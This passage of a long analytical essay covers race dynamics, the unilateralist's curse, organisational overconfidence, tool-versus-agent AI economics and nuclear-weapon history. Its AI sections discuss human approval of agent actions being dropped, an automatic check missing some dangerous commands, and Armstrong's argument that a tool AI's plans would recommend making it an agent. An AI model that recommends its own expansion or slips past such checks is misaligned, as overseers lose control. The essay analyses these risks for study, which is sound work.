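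What the developers share makes an enormous difference. The next table applies different ways of deciding to the same five developers.

| How the five decide | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| Each follows its own independent judgement | 41% |
| All follow one developer's judgement | 10% |
| They hold a majority vote and obey it | 0.9% |
| They pool their evidence and act on the average estimate | 0.2% |

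The last row assumes that the developers' errors follow a normal distribution. In the second row, the developers are all right or all wrong together, so one mistake leads to five dangerous systems instead of one. The expected number of dangerous systems is 0.5 in both the first and second rows. The second row is still much safer than the first if a single disaster would ruin everybody, but it is no safer for a tool that harms its own users.

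Agreement is weaker evidence when people share a source. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* describes a hypothetical population in which most people follow one guru, so the guru's view looks like the majority view. Similarly, if five AI companies all rely on the same safety test and it misses a flaw, their unanimous vote carries no more information than one company's opinion.

Developers who can't talk to each other can still correct for the curse by demanding better evidence before they act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a typical error in estimating a project's value is 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. Few executives will do this calculation, but a company that finds itself alone in thinking a system is safe should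 suspect that it is mistaken.

A vote among the companies able to build advanced AI would exclude people who never acquired that ability because they thought building it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues note that excluding such people skews the result towards action.

In a race, one rival's optimism can also lead others to build. When the danger is 12%, each rival in the earlier example abstains only if it expects the other to abstain. If one wrongly decides that its system is safe and builds, the other's break-even probability rises to 13.6%. That is above the 12% danger, so the other builds too, even though it knows the exact danger.

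Tan finds that fear of disaster can make this worse. A developer might put its own chance of causing a disaster at 5% and its rival's at 15%, and believe that building first would stop the rival. Building first then seems to cut the risk by ten percentage points, which prevents 100 units of expected harm if a disaster would do 1,000 units, and 1,000 if it would do 10,000. The worse the developer thinks a disaster would be, the more eager it is to build. Its rival may believe the reverse, in which case at least one of them must be wrong.

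It is less clear how often the curse matters in practice. Stuart Armstrong, who helped create the original race model, argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that institutions usually contain it. A chemist who is too optimistic about a malaria drug does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the mistake, and a market economy needs people who try ideas that most others think worthless. Armstrong expected the curse to matter for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought future AI would fit all three categories. A narrow tool that must pass independent trials before use is much more like the malaria drug.

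People who acted alone against the majority view have sometimes been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in societies that were too deferential to authority.

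### Overrating one's own control

The 10% error rate above applies if developers make honest, random mistakes. If something makes them all more optimistic, raising each one's chance of wrongly judging the system safe to 20%, the chance that at least one of five builds it rises from 41% to 67%.

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify, and predicted that it would occur when a game of chance resembled a game of skill. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. Those facing the nervous opponent bet more, although the opponent's manner couldn't affect the odds. In another, people who chose their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who were given one.

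A third study tested the effect of involvement. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, some participants dealt with their lottery ticket over several days, while others did everything on the day of purchase. Langer then offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the participants involved over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

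Across six studies, Langer identified four causes of the illusion: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity. An AI laboratory has plenty of each.

Later work has weakened the case for an illusion of control, especially the claim that choice produces one. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it really improved their odds. The exceptions probably arose because some people already believed that certain tickets were luckier. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, covers a different experiment, in which people who guessed coin tosses correctly early on came to think they were good at it. One replication succeeded, with a smaller effect than expected, and another had mixed results.

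None of this is strong evidence about engineers. Langer's participants had no control at all, while an AI developer has some and has to judge how much. Psychologists have also found that people tend to underestimate their control when they have a lot of it.

Organisations can gradually become overconfident even when their engineers are competent and examine the evidence carefully. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Something happens that the design doesn't allow for, but nobody gets hurt. Staff study it, decide it is tolerable and carry on. The next time it happens, they compare it with the previous occasion instead of the original design, so a slightly worse result looks normal.

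Vaughan studied the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage them, but it did on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint had enough safety margin. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their conclusion.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, gave an example of the reasoning. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the design called for no erosion, so any erosion meant that they didn't understand the joint.

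In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching *Challenger* the next day in unusually cold weather. NASA officials challenged them to prove the danger, and the company's managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before the accident. By the earlier formula, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%.

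Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger launch, so stricter obedience wouldn't have helped. An AI company could likewise come to accept more risk without breaking its rules if it gave an agent wider permissions after every month without an incident. To guard against this, it could write down in advance which events would count as failures and have someone outside the project decide whether an exception is acceptable.

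### What makes builders cautious

Improving control is still the main way to make AI less harmful, and risk compensation is a poor reason to do less of it. Safety research backfires only if the danger was deterring someone from building. If both rivals in the first example would have built despite a 12% risk of disaster each, cutting that risk to 8% lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 22.6% to 15.4%.

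The example leaves out other reasons for builders to be cautious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result of a race. If lawsuits and lost customers raised the cost of a disaster from 1,000 to 2,000, the break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. For a developer that expected its rival to build, it would fall from 13.6% to 7.1%, so neither would build if the probability of disaster were 8%. This deterrent works best for harms a company can survive, because a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

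Deployers can be too cautious. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path in San Francisco. Cruise soon took its whole fleet off the road. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) notes that the accident didn't contradict the statistics on how safe robotaxis were compared with human drivers, and that overall safety rates seem to have mattered little to the decision. Deployers get the blame for accidents their systems cause and little credit for those they prevent, so deploying a system can look bad to them even when it is good for passengers. But Cruise wasn't acting only out of caution, since California had already suspended its permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident.

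Rules can add to this caution if they apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard. Adequate standards for both companies make the product safer and can also improve its performance, because each company can rely on the other to do its share.

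## Whether a tool AI would stay a tool

A developer may decide to sell a tool instead of an agent because of possible lawsuits or strict standards. But its customers might pay more for software that acts by itself, and its rivals might sell it to them. Several writers expect this pressure to turn most useful tools into agents.

### The cost of asking a person

The best-known version of the argument comes from Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern, an independent researcher, starts with the time a person takes to approve each action. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts come to take up most of the time. If approval takes a share h of the original time and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

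1/(h + (1 − h)/k),

which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast.

In the following constructed example, a person always needs six minutes to approve the steps of a job.

| Machine's time | Person's time | Total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
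| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 11 times |

The firm gains far more by doing without the person in the last row than in the first, even though the person is no slower. As AI gets faster, a firm may even accept an agent that is worse in other ways.

Human approval can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

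Customers often want the outcome more than the advice. A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and might prefer not to drive at all. A firm that sells the outcome can charge for both the tool's work and the work of the person who would have used it.

### Learning by choosing

Gwern puts more weight on a second claim, that acting makes a system more capable as well as more useful. One reason is that a system can learn from less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose it has to find the lowest of 1,000 possible loads that breaks a machine part. Testing loads at random would take roughly 1,000 attempts. A system that picks its own tests can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about 10. Real problems can rarely be halved this cleanly, but Gwern cites experimental designs that adapt to early results and gain 50% or more over fixed ones.

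A system can also choose to use more computation on hard questions and less on easy ones. And it can try things nobody has tried. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, as he acknowledges. It also compares only performance, and a buyer who could be ruined by one bad action has reason to prefer a system that can't act.

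A bigger weakness of the second claim is that a system can act during training without acting in the finished product, so the claim is a better reason for developers to train systems to act than for customers to let them. A developer could train a program by letting it play against itself and then sell it as a tool that recommends moves. Letting a system choose which photographs to learn from is also very different from letting it send email. But a system does have to act in the real world to learn when the useful experiments happen there, for instance when it improves a company's software by changing it and observing the results.

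If both claims hold, users of tools fall behind in speed and quality, and firms switch to agents to keep up. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the switch, but he expects the pressure to remain.

### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason, independent of competition, that a tool AI might not stay a tool. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so for almost any goal, a clever enough planner would recommend turning the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. The recommendation might not be explicit. The plan could involve copying the software into an agent, or lead people to consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

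Gwern's economic argument assumes only that customers are impatient, and it applies to quite simple software. Armstrong's argument assumes a planner that can recognise its own usefulness and a person who accepts its plan. Even a government with no rivals could face the problem Armstrong describes.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether an instruction could prevent this. One argued that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. A person can still refuse the plan, but only if they understand it. Another commenter wondered how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This could happen without any scheming by the software, as with the system administrator who let programs act once their answers were reliable.

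Training is a third way a tool AI could become an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make AI a docile tool just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Developers are also making AI more agentic on purpose, because their users want it.

### What a world of agents might be worth

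Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates how much economic growth a society would give up by keeping AI as a tool. The study, from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, output depends on

K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65,

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. In Agent World, it depends on

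K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65,

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each agent can replace, from 1 to 10. Research follows the same pattern. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while agents work as additional researchers.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain inputs. Growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points, though the median difference is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the simulations, in which agents are inefficient and short of computing power, but only by about 0.1 points.

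A minority of simulations with explosive growth pull up the averages. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as the other economy after 20 years. That would still be an enormous gain, but less than half the headline figure.

Agent World wins largely because of how the model defines the two worlds. Only people can work or do research independently in Tool World, so the size of the human population limits its growth. In Agent World, a society can add workers by buying computers. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and classifies it as highly speculative.

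In the model, growth improves only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, and the explosive gains come when they exceed 90%. If that is right, a cautious society that allowed agents in only a few industries would miss most of the benefit.

The model measures an incentive to build agents, but it can't show whether building them would be good overall. Agent World assumes that people have solved how to keep agents safe and aligned with human aims, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or unrest. The model also has only one economy, so it leaves out the fear that a rival country will build agents first.

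Sytsma calculates that for Tool World to be the better choice up to 2045, the benefits missing from the model, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of GDP, a decision-maker who weighed that loss in proportion to its size would find Tool World worth choosing if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. This is a surprisingly small reduction for a model so favourable to agents, although it would have to be larger if the difference in growth continued after 2045.

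Individual developers face a different calculation from the economy as a whole, because they keep only part of the extra output, bear only part of the danger, and may lose customers by waiting. But even the whole economy has a strong incentive to hurry if the safety assumption holds. In the model, the median value of agents being able to start multiplying themselves a year sooner is about 60% of annual GDP. The simulations provide no evidence that the safety assumption does hold.

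### Intelligence without agency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but disputes that intelligence has to come from agency. Barak's 2023 essay, *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, compares a large language model to a forklift whose strength can be used by whoever is driving, whether a person or another AI. Developers train such models mainly to predict text. A model can make trillions of predictions on stored data, which would take far too long if it had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computation used to build models such as GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, with only a light adapter added to make a useful chatbot.

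This is a good answer to the claim that tools must be less intelligent, though it weakens as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. It gives much less reason to think that tools will stay tools. If 99.9% of the work goes into a model that only predicts, turning it into an agent takes the remaining 0.1%. A developer that builds a very capable tool would then be close to having a very capable agent, and so would anyone who stole the tool.

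Eric Drexler also separates intelligence from agency. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, he describes advanced AI as a collection of services, including the service of developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them. In the later *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he warns that superintelligent agents could still emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He wants people to consider using many systems, each easier to inspect and manage, to do the work of one powerful agent.

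*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a similar point about individual products, treating an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability. Competition influences who makes that decision and how.

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting to change it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) endorses the idea and cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a tool that has already sped up science. AlphaFold is a strong example because a predicted structure is useful as soon as a biologist can read it. But in much of science, the work continues after the system gives an answer. A researcher who wants a better battery, for example, has to keep building and testing batteries, so a system that can run the next test has an advantage over one that can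 only describe it.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want the law to restrict AGI, so they don't rely on tools winning in an open market. Binding limits can work even if Gwern is right about the economics, because a company that sells only tools would no longer lose customers to one that sells forbidden agents. But the limits also have to bind rivals abroad, and inspectors would have to detect when a tool has become an agent, which may take only a new setting or permission.

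A milder limit is to require a person to sign off on the AI's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks already call for people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions. If every competitor must get a person's sign-off, none can gain by skipping it, but they can still compete to make it quicker. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents give overseers almost none of the support they need to judge the work, and that long use of AI wears down the skills they need to do so.

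### What users allowed in 2025 and 2026

Agents became much better at finishing whole jobs during this period. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

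An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. Suppose that a project takes five hours with the help of a tool. Alternatively, a person can give it to an agent, spend an hour checking the result, and do the work with the tool if the agent has failed. With a success rate of s, this takes an average of

1 + 5(1 − s) hours.

If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first takes 5.9 hours on average, so using the tool alone is better. At a 41.3% success rate the average is 3.9 hours, so the agent is worth trying first. The two options take equally long at a success rate of 20%. If checking the result took three hours instead of one, the agent would have to succeed 60% of the time to match the tool. How easily a person can check the result therefore matters as much as how good the agent is.

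Users have given agents more freedom as they got used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. People who distrust the agent may also have stopped using it, which would make the experienced group look more trusting than new users will become.

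The same study covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the share with a person involved fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude judged all this from limited information, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

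*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) finds the same trend outside a single company. It covers 177,436 publicly available add-ons that connect AI agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to add-ons for taking action, such as editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65%. The rest went to add-ons that only read or analysed information. Stein estimates use from downloads, so some downloaded add-ons may never have been run. By February 2026, AI was also helping to write 62% of new add-on packages, up from 6% in January 2025. This is a mild form of what Armstrong described, in which AI helps to extend what AI can do, although here people asked for the help.

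In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve each action. An automatic check now reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. By October the company was preparing to make this the default in most of its Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026) gives Gwern's reason for the change, that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

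According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), asking users to approve actions didn't provide much protection. Users had approved 97% of the requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command while working, and only 13.6% refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused less often as they tired of the requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, though, and might have taken more care with their own files.

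Business customers who adopted the automatic check completed about 25% more code changes. Anthropic doesn't show that the check caused the whole increase, and keen users probably adopted it first. But a rival that believed the figure would have a good reason to copy the check.

Willison (2026), a programmer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but he wants independent confirmation that auto mode does. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and doubts that it could stop an agent from installing a harmful program that looks like a normal part of the job. He had predicted that coding agents would have their own *Challenger* disaster in 2026. He prefers to keep agents away from data or tools that could do serious harm.

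Claude Code was an agent before the change, but the approvals had formally left each decision to a person. Gwern's argument predicts their removal. People kept some control, however, by moving their approval from the individual steps to the plan and the result, where they have more to judge and delay the work less. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual actions. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work alone and engineers review the finished code.

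Most of this evidence comes from software, which accounts for 90% of the downloads in Stein's study. Programmers can usually test the result and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. Nurses and judges can't, so how quickly programming has changed is a poor guide to how quickly their work will change.

### When approval is worth its cost

Asking a person to approve an action is worthwhile when

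chance of harm × chance that the person catches it × size of the harm > cost of asking.

Suppose that reviewing an action takes half a minute of a programmer's time, worth $0.50, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions is worth paying if the typical harm exceeds about $5,600. For one who catches 13.6%, as the testers did, the threshold is about $37,000. If an automatic check is already running, a reviewer helps only by catching what it misses. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. If a reviewer stops only 6 more of every 1,053 harmful actions, the typical harm would have to be nearly $900,000 to justify paying for the review.

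A firm that follows this rule will stop asking for human approval of routine actions but keep asking for it on a few very serious ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. The delay from review also matters less when the rest of the process is slow. An extra day spent deciding which drug to test matters little if the trial lasts for years.

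| Task | Likely arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug to test | Tool | The trial is slow, so careful review costs little |
| Diagnosing a patient | Tool | A missed illness is hard to undo, and a doctor has to answer for it |
| Approving a large, unusual payment | Tool | There are few decisions, and each can be very costly |
| Fixing a software bug | Agent, with a person reviewing the result | Testing is cheap and mistakes are usually reversible |
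| Trading within milliseconds | Agent, with fixed limits | Nobody can approve the trades in time |

As with the decision to build, a firm deciding whether to drop a human check has little reason to count harm to other people, and waiting becomes more expensive once a competitor has dropped it. So without regulation, tools are least likely to stay tools in jobs that involve many quick decisions and where mistakes hurt people other than the seller and buyer.

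## Hazardous technologies that were built

Models and experiments can explain why a developer might build something dangerous, but they can't establish that real decision-makers think this way. Historical cases can test this, though less rigorously. People developed the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet biological weapons of the 1970s and 1980s, and leaded petrol after someone had pointed out the danger. In each case we can ask who knew of the hazard and when, why they thought they could control it, which rival they feared, whether that fear was accurate, and what happened.

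Somebody went ahead in all four cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Estimating how often would also require looking at technologies that people gave up.

### The atomic bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might make an atomic bomb possible. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned the British government that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best response was to have one too. Frisch later explained that he didn't keep quiet because Britain was at war, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had probably had it already (quoted in Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

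Fear of Germany didn't produce a race until a few stubborn people made officials act on it. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939, but a badly run committee then handled the American work for about three years and spent roughly $15 million. After British scientists pressed the case in Washington, the United States spent $1.8 billion in the next three years, over a hundred times as much.

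In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of a group of physicists working under Robert Oppenheimer, noticed that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer of air in the same way, the fire would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

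A fire in the air can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the hot air loses it, so the physicists compared the two rates. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that the surrounding air is too transparent to trap. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted much more readily than anyone expected. Even then, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains at the worst temperature they considered, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

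The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Under the break-even rule, if abstaining lost nothing, he would have been counting the end of the world as about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. But Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later denied that these had left any such chance, so the figure may not have affected the decision.

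Ord admires the scientists for checking at all, but he criticises how they did it. A few people did the work in secret, with no outside review, when their own country stood to gain from a reassuring answer. He would have liked a second team to analyse the problem independently and a "red team" to make the best possible case for stopping. He also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which American weapons scientists predicted a 5-megaton explosion and got one three times as large. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form.

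It is a little harsh to compare the atmosphere calculation with predictions of a new bomb's yield. Predicting yield requires getting many details right, while the atmosphere calculation only had to show that one quantity was larger than another under pessimistic assumptions. By the standards of a modern safety case, it was a fairly good argument with poor review. It also covered only the risk of destroying the world by accident, and the physicists could not calculate what governments would do with a bomb that worked as intended.

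The German nuclear effort was real but much further behind than the Allies believed. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb programme, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Historians disagree about why. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, deliberately held the work back. Most specialists reject this. Mark Walker, for example, argues that German officials and scientists concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

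Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Heisenberg couldn't tell him for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that one might turn the earth into a star. This was at most a minor reason for German restraint, since Hitler already thought there was little to gain from the research.

Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb. Ord still considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable in hindsight. Germany started early, spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, and in April 1942 was about three months ahead in one important reactor experiment. Racing also had a drawback, because signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

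In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave after hearing that the Germans had given up. People usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before the bombing of Japan. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

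Rotblat's case is complicated because he was also desperate for news of his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and he agreed to give this as his reason for leaving. Martin Underwood found discrepancies between Rotblat's papers and Rotblat's later account. But nobody disputes that almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat thought that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to leave the moral question to others.

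By then officials had other reasons to continue the project. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already paid for most of the factories, so finishing the bomb would cost far less than had already been spent. Groves aimed to have a weapon before the war ended, and the first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Gar Alperovitz has argued that officials decided to use them in large part to intimidate the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein and others regard intimidation as a welcome side effect of a decision that officials would have made anyway.

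The work Allied scientists did to stay ahead of Germany also helped their next rival, the Soviet Union, build a bomb sooner. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb and bringing them in as partners to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the plan. As Ord notes, sharing the secret would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had much of it.

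### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Within weeks, officials were debating whether to build a "Super", a bomb that uses an atomic explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, thought such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission acknowledged that it couldn't settle the question by itself.

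The commission's scientific advisers knew that the hazard was the weapon's own destructive power. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met at the end of October and told the commission that only the difficulty of delivery limited the Super's power, since deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, was cheap and designers could keep adding more. It estimated that an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the members present would recommend a high-priority programme.

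They disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote that a super bomb might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted the US president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Glenn Seaborg, who was abroad, had written that he deplored the prospect but couldn't conclude that the country should hold back.

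At a 1954 government hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, a lawyer asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He added that the committee had told the commission its opposition couldn't be unqualified and permanent.

The committee's report also asked for more material for atomic bombs and for smaller ones that armies could use in battle, so it wasn't recommending general restraint. The majority thought the Soviet Union might well build a Super, but that an American one wouldn't deter it from doing so. If the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the majority argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the break-even rule, the United States would lose little by abstaining even if its rival succeeded.

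A hydrogen bomb has to be tested, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that instruments could detect a test from abroad, so their pledge could work even without inspectors. A country that broke it would probably be caught before it had a usable weapon, while the other country still had its atomic bombs. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can stop together under a similar condition, when each quickly sees what the other does.

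Those who favoured building the bomb thought that not building it would be far worse. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, argued that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade the Soviet government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told the president that it would be intolerable if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. They also saw little sense in arguing that one weapon was more immoral than another. Teller had written to Fermi in 1945 that, if the bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years.

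On 31 January 1950, President Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb. According to David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed a crash programme, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said there was no choice. Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue. He then learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed American weapons secrets to the Soviet Union, and in March he approved preparations for producing the bomb.

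American officials had little direct evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, but they guessed correctly that one existed. A group that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on the bomb since 1948. The United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb of about 0.4 megatons in August 1953 and a more advanced one of 1.6 megatons in November 1955.

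Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt to work on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a sign of weakness, and continued their own. But Herbert York, the first director of a laboratory set up to speed up the American work, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up, because its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime.

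Sakharov argued that holding back wouldn't have stopped the Soviet Union, and York argued that it would have been fairly safe anyway. Both can be right, and the committee's majority had said both in 1949. But the majority couldn't prove that waiting was safe, and for a president, being wrong about that would have been much worse than building an unnecessary bomb.

The committee had foreseen some of the hazards. Its majority had worried about radioactivity from even a few explosions. In 1954, fallout from the Castle Bravo test sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Both countries went on to build thousands of hydrogen bombs, though none has been used in war.

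### Soviet biological weapons

The United States stopped its offensive biological weapons programme first. President Nixon announced its end on 25 November 1969, and according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons.

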